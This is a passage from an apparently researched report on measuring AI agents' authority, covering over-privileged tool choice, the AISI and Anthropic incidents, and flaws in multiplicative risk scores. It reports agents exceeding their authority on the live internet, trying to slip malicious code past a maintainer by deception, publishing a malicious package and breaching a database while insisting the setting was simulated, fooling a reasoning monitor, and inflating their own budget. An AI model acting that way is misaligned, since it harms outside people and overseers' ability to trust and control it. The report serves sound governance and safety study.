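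The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call works. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

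Tool failures made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A test in which every tool worked the first time would have missed most of these cases. Logs from a period without failures would have the same limitation.

General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at these choices reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

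A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) labeled each tool's description with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce them. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the agent had tried every ordinary tool once. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. In the best configuration, the agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

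The labels and the instruction do not reduce the authority the agent holds, because it can ignore both and still use the powerful tools. Removing those tools would reduce its authority, and the agent could still complete the task with the ordinary ones.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, agents under test took actions that the testers never intended against real people and organisations. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

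AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full ability. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving changes, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

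In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The permission record would have accurately listed internet access. But an agent can use the same connection to download a tool or message a stranger, so the reachable outcomes included attempts to deceive people whom AISI had never considered part of the test.

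The 122 runs also show why we can't conclude that an agent lacks authority because it didn't use it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the other five models took none. Yet every run had the internet access that made such actions possible. If AISI had performed only 20 of these runs, chosen at random, it would have had about a 15% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

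AISI had similarly relied on its agents' behaviour. It hadn't told them to keep their internet use within the task, because earlier experience gave it no clear reason to think models with alignment training needed that instruction. It acknowledges that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it about three days later, on the morning of the 28th. Stopping every run then took less than an hour. AISI is now introducing real-time monitoring of evaluations and finer controls on internet access.

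One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. These separate runs were connected through a public website that all of them could reach, so a graph of AISI's own systems would not have shown the connection.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents involved seven runs of cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. AISI had intended its agents to have access but not to use it as they did, whereas Anthropic had not intended its models to have access at all.

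In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then gained access to a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that account in September, after a closer study found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have made a similar mistake with Mythos 5,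 because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated.

An agent that behaves well in one logged run may behave badly in another. One internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted that run from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. In a simulated reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had the same options available.

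To find the incidents, Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that included the fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan selected. The larger search found no other case of similar severity. Checking the agents' authority directly would have been much easier, because one attempt to connect to an outside address from inside the exercise could have revealed the open connection before any model started work.

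## Multiplying the dimensions into one score

Measuring scope, duration, number of actions, spread and irreversibility gives an analyst several results for each agent. These are manageable for one refund agent, but a company with 400 agents will want to know which ones to examine first. A common way to rank them is to rate each dimension and multiply the ratings.

Multiplication is easy to do in a spreadsheet. The score rises when any factor rises and falls to zero when any factor is zero, which seems right because an agent with no permissions can do nothing however long it runs. Sometimes the method is exactly right, as it was for the $60,000 that the refund agent could pay out in a night (an illustrative figure, like all the others for this agent). But that calculation multiplied amounts, whereas most published scores for AI agents multiply or add ratings that somebody chose.

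### Products in use

The plainest example comes from an industry body. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) introduces this formula for assessing AI systems:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Its examples run from a content helper that scores 1 to an agent that can change access rules in a live system, which scores 48. The Cloud Security Alliance favors multiplication because small improvements to autonomy or permissions can lower the score considerably. But the size of the reduction depends on the starting rating. Lowering a rating from 2 to 1 halves the score, while lowering one from 4 to 3 cuts it by only a quarter. A team that wanted a better score would therefore work on the dimensions that were already fairly safe.

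The score also doesn't show which dimensions the risk comes from. Ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 1 multiply to 48, and so do ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 2.

Spinov's *Blast Radius of an AI Agent's API Key* describes a developer's tool for rating credentials, included here only as an example of practice. The article gives the formula as scope × isolation × lifetime × revocability, but the code adds the four ratings. Each rating can reach 25, and higher is worse. The last column below shows the result of multiplying the same ratings instead, rescaled so that the maximum is 100.

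| Credential | Scope, isolation, lifetime, revocability | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad token shared across environments | 25, 25, 25, 16 | 91 | 64 |
| Broad key that never expires and that nobody can revoke | 25, 3, 25, 25 | 78 | 12 |
| Narrow key for a maps service | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 14 | 0.04 |

Spinov rates the first two as critical. Multiplication would give the second a fairly low score because the key works in only one environment, even though that environment is the live one and the key can do anything there. Adding was the better choice for this key, whatever the article calls the method. Spinov acknowledges that the weights are opinions.

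Shi and colleagues use a product to decide whether an agent may take a particular action. Their safety margin ratio (SMR) divides trust by risk:

SMR = (T<sub>B</sub> × T<sub>I</sub>) / R<sub>P</sub>

T<sub>B</sub>, trust in the agent's information, is the product of scores for where the information came from, how confident the model is and how consistent its conclusions are. T<sub>I</sub>, trust in the plan, is the product of a score for the tool and a score for the safety of what the tool will return. R<sub>P</sub> is the highest of three risk scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and scope. All the scores run from 0 to 1. The software allows the action if the ratio is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the ratio is below a lower one, and asks the user if the ratio is in between.

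One of Shi and colleagues' cases is a phone agent that tried to buy tickets in December 2025 by tapping the screen faster than a person could. Services then froze users' accounts. The case scores 1.0 for trust in the instruction, 0.9 for the tool and 0.2 for the robotic tapping. Dividing the product of these scores by a risk of 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.2, far below the threshold of 1.2. In another case, an agent reads an advertisement containing a hidden instruction to transfer money, and the ratio is 0.09 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027. Shi and colleagues assigned these scores themselves to cases they already knew were bad, so the results show how the formula works but don't test it.

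The thresholds are also a problem. At a risk of 0.9, even perfect trust gives a ratio of only 1/0.9 = 1.11, so no such action could reach 1.2. A company may well want a person to confirm every payment, but it could write that rule directly, without trust scores. Multiplying many scores also lowers the result. Five trust scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, so adding another check makes every agent that doesn't get a perfect score on it look less trustworthy.

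### The dominance problem

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for the AI agents in a bank's inventory. They start from a simple formula, which they reject:

R = I × A + T

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools. A tool's weight is 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones.

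One agent in their simulated inventory indexes logs and documents. It has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools, which contribute 30 of its 32 points. By the same formula, an agent that values collateral would score 29, and one that raises the alarm when traders exceed their limits would score 30.5, although both have an impact of 7. Narayanan and Nagaraj call this the dominance problem, because a long list of harmless tools outweighs real danger.

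Their correction caps the tool score at 20 and gives it less weight:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × min(T, 20)

The maximum score is now 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above go into the top tier, and those below 15.2 go into the bottom one. The indexing agent's score falls to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, which correctly puts it in the bottom tier. Tools can add at most 8 points, so they can't lift an otherwise harmless agent out of that tier.

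The paper's abstract overstates this by claiming that tool breadth alone can never raise an agent's tier. It can if the agent is near a boundary. An agent with an impact of 5, an autonomy of 4 and no tools scores 12, which puts it in the bottom tier. Adding twenty read-only tools would raise its score to 16, in the middle tier.

The cap also creates a new distortion. The formula treats forty read-only tools and four tools that make wire transfers as equal, because both sets reach the cap.

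### Weighted averages

Some frameworks avoid products and take a weighted average. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, rate each action from 0 to 1 on a set of risk dimensions. If s<sub>d</sub> is the rating on dimension *d*, averaged over the contexts that apply, and u<sub>d</sub> is the weight of that dimension, the score is:

γ = 100 × (sum of u<sub>d</sub> × s<sub>d</sub>) / (sum of u<sub>d</sub>)

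A sample policy automatically approves any action that scores under 30 and sends any action that scores 60 or more to a person for review. In one example, an agent that signs up for websites scores 58, so the software asks the user to confirm an email address first.

A long list of harmless tools doesn't inflate an average as it does a sum, but adding low-scoring dimensions can dilute an average. Suppose the 58 came from five equally weighted dimensions. Adding five more on which the agent scores zero would halve the result to 29, and the sample policy would approve the action without human review. This could easily happen, because *AURA* takes its core dimensions from eleven governance frameworks and lets a language model generate more while the agent runs.

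Hossain and colleagues fix the list at five dimensions, each with a rating from 0 to 3:

score = (2F + 1.5G + 1.5V + 2B + 2C) / 2.7

F is how easily outside text can steer the skill, G is the sensitivity of its data, V is irreversibility, B is blast radius, and C is how much more harm the skill enables when combined with other skills. Dividing the result by 2.7 puts it on a scale from 0 to 10, where scores below 4 are "Low".

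They report that the ranking is robust to moderate changes in the weights. With equal weights, the average for skills that corrupt an agent's memory moves only from 6.65 to 6.59. But the five average ratings for those skills all lie between 1.56 and 2.11, so almost any weights would give about the same score. The weights matter more when a skill's ratings are uneven. For example, a skill that permanently deletes its own user's health records, follows fixed instructions and gains nothing from combination with other skills gets 3 for data, 3 for irreversibility and 0 for the rest. It scores 3.3 (Low) with the original weights and 4.0 (Medium) with equal weights.

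The choice of rater may matter more than the weights. Hossain and colleagues had four language models rate a set of skills, and the average score ranged from 1.74 to 5.57 depending on the model.

They also keep this score separate from the skill's overall verdict and from its CVSS score, the standard severity score for software flaws, because merging the three would hide cases where they conflict. By the same argument, combining the five ratings in their formula hides cases where those ratings conflict.

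### Rankings that depend on the labels

Suppose an analyst rates two agents from 1 to 5 for severity, spread and duration. Agent X gets (5, 1, 4) and agent Y gets (3, 3, 3). The products are 20 and 27, so Y appears more dangerous.

These scales are ordinal, so only the order of the labels matters. The analyst could just as well have labelled the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would give X a score of 16 × 1 × 8 = 128 and Y a score of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

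| Labels for the five levels | Agent X | Agent Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 | 27 | Y |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 128 | 64 | X |

Neither the agents nor anyone's judgement of them has changed. Adding the ratings doesn't solve the problem. With the ordinary labels, X totals 10 and Y totals 9, but with labels of 1, 5, 9, 10 and 11, X would total 22 and Y 27.

Some rankings stay the same under any relabelling. If one agent's rating is at least as high as another's on every dimension, and higher on one, its score will be higher. The maps key in Spinov's example is no worse than either of the others on any dimension, so every reasonable method will give it the lowest score. The order of the other two depends on the method, because one is worse for isolation and the other for revocability.

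Real scales often have very uneven steps. In *Risk Score = Likelihood Rating x Impact Rating*, a risk table from Fleming College in Canada, a likelihood of 1 means within 25 years, 2 means within 10 years, 4 means once a year and 5 means several times a year. An impact of 4 covers losses above $1 million, and 5 covers those above $3.5 million. A loss of $20 million once in ten years averages $2 million a year and scores 2 × 5 = 10. A loss of $1.1 million every year scores 4 × 4 = 16, although the average loss is little more than half as large.

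If each step on a scale multiplies the real amount by the same factor, the ratings behave like logarithms, so they should be added, and multiplying them is meaningless. Suppose every step means a doubling. X's sum of 10 is then one step above Y's 9, so X is twice as large, which agrees with 128 and 64.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, warns about this in its scoring system for flaws in AI agents. It says the scores "are not interval data", tells users not to average them, and advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical. But the formula behind the scores adds up ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the result by further ratings, so the warning applies to its inputs too. OWASP also considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because the boundary between medium and high is at 7.0, but it is hard to see why a boundary alone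 should make a gap of 0.4 matter more.

### Dimensions that interact

Even with better scales, multiplying the factors works only if each has the same proportional effect whatever the values of the others, and the refund agent's undo window violates that condition.

If the agent runs for ten hours before anyone notices, the shop can no longer cancel $48,000 of the $60,000 it has paid out in refunds, or 80%. The table compares the losses an analyst would predict by using 0.8 as a fixed irreversibility factor with those that the undo-window calculation gives.

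| Case | Paid out | Predicted loss (× 0.8) | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery after 2 hours | $12,000 | $9,600 | $0 |
| Discovery after 4 hours | $24,000 | $19,200 | $12,000 |
| Discovery after 6 hours | $36,000 | $28,800 | $24,000 |
| Discovery after 10 hours | $60,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Discovery after 10 hours, with a limit of $2,000 in 24 hours | $2,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |

The factor is right only for the night the analyst derived it from. After two hours, it predicts a loss of $9,600, even though the shop can still cancel everything. With the $2,000 limit, it is too low, because by morning none of that money can be recovered. No other fixed factor would be right for every case in the table, because the share that can't be recovered ranges from 0 to 100%.

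Limits interact with the other dimensions in the same way. Without a total limit, doubling the agent's rate doubles what it can pay out in a night, but with a $2,000 limit, the agent just reaches the limit in 10 minutes instead of 20.

### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying the dimensions can also count one fact twice. In *Recursive Governance*, the benchmark for the highest impact rating is direct write access to a trading system or credit engine with no human confirmation. The absence of human confirmation also determines the autonomy rating. If a bank removes the approval step from its trading agent, both ratings go up, and the formula multiplies them. The agent's write access is also counted twice, because it raises the tool score as well as the impact rating.

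The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact as the maximum plausible harm in one adverse scenario, given the autonomy and permissions granted to the agent. The impact rating therefore already reflects autonomy and permission, and the formula counts them again when it multiplies by each. If the refund agent's limit rose from $100 to $10,000, an assessor could reasonably double both the permission and impact ratings, and this single change would quadruple the score.

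The safety margin ratio can count an unfamiliar website twice, because the website lowers the score for the source of the information and may also lower the score for the safety of what the tool returns. Hossain and colleagues noticed a similar overlap between their ratings and CVSS. They reduced the weights for data sensitivity and irreversibility from 2 to 1.5, which limits the overlap but doesn't remove it, and they describe the weights as a design choice. A cleaner remedy is to define impact assuming that nobody intervenes, and to use a separate factor for how often somebody would.

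### False zeros

A product is zero whenever one factor is zero, which is correct only if that zero means none of the quantity is present. On a rating scale, zero often means "lowest category" instead. Hossain and colleagues, for example, rate the irreversibility of anything that only reads as 0. If an analyst multiplied that rating by spread and number of actions, an agent that could read every customer record in the shop would score zero, no matter how many records it read or could later leak.

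Starting the scale at 1 prevents this but gives a positive score to agents that have no route to the outcome. OWASP uses a different safeguard. Its last step multiplies the score by a factor for existing protections, which never goes below 0.67 because OWASP judges that no protection can remove all the risk an agent adds. That is sensible if the protection is an instruction to the model or a tired reviewer, but too cautious if it is a payment service that refuses every refund above $100. If software blocks every route to an outcome, the agent has zero authority over that outcome, so a formula that keeps two-thirds of the score is wrong.

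### One catastrophic rating among low ones

An agent with one very high rating can get a low score if its other ratings are low, even when none of them is zero. An agent rated (5, 1, 1) has a product of 5, while one rated (2, 2, 2) has a product of 8. If the rating of 5 means that the first agent could permanently delete a hospital's patient records, most people would want to examine it first, despite its lower score.

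Weighted averages do this too. The table shows how several formulas treat an agent with one or two extreme ratings.

| Formula | Ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product of three ratings from 1 to 5 | 5, 1, 1 | 5 out of 125 |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra, five equal dimensions | One at the maximum, four at zero | 20 out of 100, approved automatically |
| Hossain and colleagues | Irreversibility 3, all others 0 | 1.67 out of 10, Low |
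| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact 9, autonomy 1, four irreversible tools | 13.4 out of 38, bottom tier |
| Shi and colleagues, risk only | One at 1.0, two at zero | 1.0 out of 1.0 |

The third row's score, 1.67, is also the average score of the skills in which Hossain and colleagues' judge found no problem. The agent in the fourth row could send wire transfers, but a person has to approve each one, and that requirement alone puts the agent in the bottom tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj require only output checks for bottom-tier agents, whereas top-tier agents must also undergo simulated attacks. The rating assumes that the approver pays attention, although Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

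*AURA* also calculates how widely the ratings vary, and recommends a targeted review when the average is low but the variation is high. The agent in the second row would score 80 out of 100 for variation, so an attentive reader would notice the problem. But the sample policy uses only the average, and approves the action.

Taking the highest rating, as Shi and colleagues do for risk, prevents low ratings from hiding a dangerous one, but it gives (5, 1, 1) and (5, 5, 5) the same score. A company could combine the two approaches by having a person review every agent with the top severity rating and using a score only to rank the rest.

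### What engineers learned from risk priority numbers

Engineers have argued for decades about scores made by multiplying ratings. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding weak points in a design, a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number.

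It has most of the faults described above. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance scores 3 × 5 × 5 = 75. The scale looks finer than it is, because only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products. In 2019, the *FMEA Handbook* published by the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the number with a table that converts the three ratings into a high, medium or low priority for action, with most emphasis on severity. The table still depends on judgement, but the people who write it can decide explicitly that a possible death outranks a frequent nuisance.

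Risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine likelihood with severity, have a similar problem. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

A simple matrix is enough to show how. Let probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and call anything above 0.5 high. A hazard that is high on both is red, one that is high on only one is yellow, and one that is low on both is green. Now compare two hazards:

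- Hazard A has a probability of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05, so its expected loss is 0.035. It is yellow.
- Hazard B has a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35, so its expected loss is 0.14. It is green.

B is four times as large but gets the safer colour. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as in this pair. Hazards from AI agents may often fit that pattern, because companies tend to let agents do small things freely but large things only rarely.

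### What rough scores are good for

Rough scores take little time or money to produce, which matters a lot when there are hundreds of agents to sort. PNNL's *Cyber Risk Assessment*, a guide from a US government laboratory, notes that ratings in words are useful for recording judgement when detailed data are missing, and that quantitative estimates take more time and money. Much of the criticism concerns comparisons between similar scores. A rough scale is enough to rank a content helper below an agent that can rewrite a live system's access rules.

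An analyst can easily test whether a ranking is trustworthy by recalculating it with labels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and then with different weights. Agents that stay near the top or bottom are probably in the right place. Agents whose positions change need a closer look, because their rank depends on the choice of labels and weights rather than on anything known about them.

A rough score is much less useful for judging whether a control works. Suppose an assessor using *Recursive Governance* gives the refund agent an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3, since the manager reviews its work every morning. The shop then adds the limit of $2,000 in any 24 hours, which cuts the most the agent can pay out in a night by a factor of 30. The agent's autonomy and tools stay the same. If the assessor lowers the impact rating from 5 to 4, the score falls by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points out of 38. A manager who saw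 only the score might decide the limit was hardly worth adding.

Where somebody can model the harm, real quantities are better than ratings. AIGI (2025), a report from an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends quantitative estimates for AI risks that allow them, and systematic scenarios where the margin of error would be unacceptably large. Even poor estimates can help if their assumptions are explicit. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post on the lessons of nuclear power, recounts that the first large study of reactor accidents drew intense criticism in 1975 and that the American regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. Still, reviewers of that study had specific data and assumptions to dispute, and they would have very little to dispute in a severity rating of 4, because its author hasn't claimed anything measurable.

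### When a product is valid

A product is valid when each factor is a real quantity and applies to the situation that the earlier factors describe. The refund agent's nightly maximum meets both conditions:

60 refunds per hour × 10 hours × $100 per refund = $60,000

Multiplying hours by refunds per hour and dollars per refund gives an amount in dollars, because the other units cancel. Ratings fail this check on units, since multiplying severity points by autonomy points doesn't give an amount of anything.

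The second condition is the same one that governs probabilities. The chance that A, B and C all happen is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Leaving out the "given" means assuming that the events are independent. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands shows the error this can cause. The automated check missed 11% of the commands and people missed 86.4%. If the two failed independently, both would miss 0.11 × 0.864 = 9.5% of the commands. Both actually missed 10.4%, because people caught only about 5% of the commands that got past the check, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The second factor should therefore be the share of the check's misses that people also miss, which is about 95%.

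The undo window can be included in a product on the same terms if we replace the fixed factor of 0.8 with the share of that run's refunds that can no longer be reversed. This share is 0 after two hours, 1/2 after four and 2/3 after six. For the four-hour run, $24,000 × 1/2 then gives the correct loss of $12,000.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong total. If another agent issues ten refunds of $100 on half its nights and 100 refunds of $10 on the others, it pays out $1,000 every night. It issues an average of 55 refunds a night, and the average of the two refund sizes is $55, but multiplying these gives $3,025. Multiplying 55 by the average size across all the refunds, about $18.18, gives the correct total of $1,000.

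Any limit that takes effect first, such as the total of $2,000 in any 24 hours, also caps a valid product. The product covers only one kind of harm, because a factor measured in dollars per refund can't account for leaked customer records.

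## Reporting authority as a profile, a set of limits or an expected loss

Multiplying real quantities can give the refund agent's nightly maximum in dollars, but the result leaves out the customer records the agent could leak. An analyst can report both by using one of three alternatives to a single score. A profile lists each dimension separately, which suits comparisons between agents. A set of limits stops an agent when it reaches any one of them, which suits controlling an agent while it works. An expected loss expresses effects in money, which suits decisions that already have a price, such as buying insurance or paying people to review the agent's actions.

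### Profiles and dominance

In an authority profile, one agent ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Economists call this relation dominance. If each agent is higher than the other on some dimension, neither ranks above the other.

Suppose the shop is choosing between two changes to its refund agent. One caps total refunds at $2,000 a day, and the other restricts the agent's emails to fixed templates with no room for customer data. The first version can pay out less and the second can disclose less, so neither ranks above the other. A score would still rank one above the other, using weights that somebody chose in advance. With a profile, the manager has to decide whether the shop would rather risk its money or its customers' data.

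The drawback is that many pairs go unranked. If two agents' results on each dimension were unrelated, so that a coin toss could decide which was higher, the chance that one dominated the other on *d* dimensions would be:

2 × (1/2)<sup>d</sup>

If the dimensions were independent, the share of agent pairs in which one agent dominates the other would be one in two for two dimensions, one in 16 for five and one in 1,024 for eleven. The true share is probably higher because real dimensions tend to rise together. An agent with broad access, for example, often keeps it for a long time. A company with 400 agents still shouldn't expect a complete ranking, but it can find the agents that no other agent dominates and examine those first.

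Merging ratings within one dimension of a profile brings back the problems of a single score. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives agents such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo and a Waymo driverless car separate ratings for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The efficacy rating, which measures an agent's power to affect its surroundings, comes from a grid that combines the size of the agent's impact with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with limited impact on the physical world and one with intermediate impact through human intermediaries both get a 3, so a reader who sees only the rating can't tell them apart.

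### The authority envelope

Shajari's authority envelope is a profile with eleven components. The table fills it in for the refund agent, whose figures are illustrative throughout.

| Component | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Issue refunds, read customer records, email customers, start helpers |
| Resources | The payment service and the customer records |
| Scope | All customers |
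| Value or risk limits | $100 a refund and 60 refunds an hour, with no total |
| Autonomy | Works unattended at night |
| Delegation | Up to three helpers with the same credential |
| Human approval | A manager, for refunds above $100 |
| Execution environment | The shop's live systems |
| Operating constraints | None |
| Obligations that come with an action | None |
| Period of validity | 30 days |

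One envelope is at least as permissive as another if it is at least as permissive in every component. It then allows every request that the other allows. For example, cutting a trading agent's limit from $10,000 an order to $5,000 shrinks its envelope without affecting its market research. If the agent gained access to a second market at the same time, the old and new envelopes could not be ranked, because each would be more permissive in one component. Shajari calls this a lateral reconfiguration. A single score could stay the same after such a change, giving no reason to check the agent's access to the new market.

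The components can depend on each other. For instance, a trading agent's order limit may differ between types of investment, so a single figure for it could mislead.

Like a permission list, the envelope records rules, so it doesn't show that the agent and its helpers could pay out $240,000 in a night. It also has no component for reversibility or detection time, although Shajari notes that the list of components isn't exhaustive. The prototype, a trading agent connected to a simulated broker, tested whether software could shrink, restore and enforce an envelope, not whether an envelope matches everything an agent can do. For measurement, the separate components and the strict rule for comparing them are worth keeping, but the entries should be outcomes rather than rules.

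### Limits that stop the agent

With separate limits, an agent can't offset high use in one dimension with low use in another. *Concordat* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, keeps separate budgets for tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls and dollars. A run stops once any limited amount reaches zero. When an agent hands work to a helper, the helper's allowance comes out of the agent's own. The six limits in *Bounded Agents* also apply separately.

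According to *Agent Contracts*, software can fully enforce limits on calls, retries and elapsed time, but can enforce a cost ceiling only approximately. Telling the model how much of its budget remains is weaker still, because the model may ignore it.

The software that enforces a limit can also have bugs. An early version of *Concordat* let an agent increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative amount. It also let runs continue after the dollar budget ran out. The next version fixed both faults, but a report written before then would have listed limits that the software didn't enforce. An analyst should try to exceed a limit before relying on it.

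Agents that share a limit can exceed it even if each one checks it first. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran a budget, and found a recurring fault in which parallel agents check a shared balance before the others have recorded their spending, so they all count on the same money. In an experiment, agents with this fault overspent in all 30 runs. Three more careful designs, including an ordinary counter that only one agent could use at a time, never overspent in 30 runs each.

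If the shop's $2,000 limit had this fault, the four agents could all check it when $1,900 had been refunded. Each could then issue another $100 refund, bringing the total to $2,300. The $300 excess is small, but it grows with the number of agents and the size of each payment.

Khan's incidents concern the bills companies pay to run their agents. A limit on those bills doesn't limit the harm an agent does, since issuing a $100 refund may cost less than a cent in tokens.

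A budget can also be measured in estimated harm. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that cautiously estimates the harm of each action and allows the action only if the estimate fits within what remains of a reserve. Otherwise the software does something safer, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. The "authority frontier" is a curve that plots the share of authority released against the size of the reserve. The next table gives points on this curve from a simulation of a customer-service agent.

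| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve of 100 units | 20% | $13 |
| Reserve of 200 units | 40% | $42 |
| Reserve of 400 units | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve of 700 units | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve of 1,000 units | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |

A reserve of 700 units released slightly more authority than the fixed cap, with about half the loss. The simulation has only five scenarios, and its author chose the loss figures, so the amounts wouldn't apply to a real shop. However, two of the design choices would. First, the simulation counts the loss from refusing a genuine claim, because otherwise blocking everything would look best. Second, the software treats a refund split into five smaller ones as a single exposure, which would stop the refund agent from sending one customer $500 in five unapproved payments.

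### From actions to an expected loss

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for measuring an agent's actions in money. Its method, trace-economic underwriting, is designed for insurers. The method scores each action in a trace, which is the record of an agent's actions during one task, then combines the scores and estimates what an insurer would have to pay.

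Each action's score is:

r = α × (w<sub>1</sub>σ(β) + w<sub>2</sub>γ + w<sub>3</sub>δ + w<sub>4</sub>ε)

Irreversibility, α, multiplies everything else and so works as a gate. If α is zero, the score is zero whatever the other factors are. Inside the brackets, β is blast radius, γ is uncertainty, δ is timing within the task, and ε is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused the harm. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts blast radius to a number between 0.5 and 1. These are some of the default values of α:

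| Action | α |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0.00 |
| Write to a file that keeps old versions | 0.10 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Complete a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

The four weights add up to 1 and depend on the type of work. For coding they are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25. For finance, the clarity of the logs gets half the weight, because an insurer pays only for harm it can trace to the agent. That makes sense for insurance, but untraceable losses are just as large for the people who suffer them.

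In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates, then runs a change on a live database. The trace has ten actions. The change to the live database scores 0.90 × 0.69 = 0.621, the edit to the program scores 0.081, and the six reads, a test and a final check all score zero. The average is only 0.070, which would hide the one dangerous step. Xu and colleagues therefore blend the average with the worst part of the trace:

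R = 0.6 × average + 0.4 × average of the worst actions

This gives 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290. A second S-shaped curve converts R to a probability of failure, here 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

That result depends on how many actions count as the worst. The example counts one, but the method's stated setting is the worst fifth, or two of the ten actions. With two, the tail would average 0.351, the probability would fall to 13%, and the expected loss would be about $3,800. The example's rule calls for intervention when the probability exceeds 15%, so the number of actions counted also determines whether anyone would stop the agent before it changed the database.

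The last step is the claimable loss, the amount an insurer expects to pay:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

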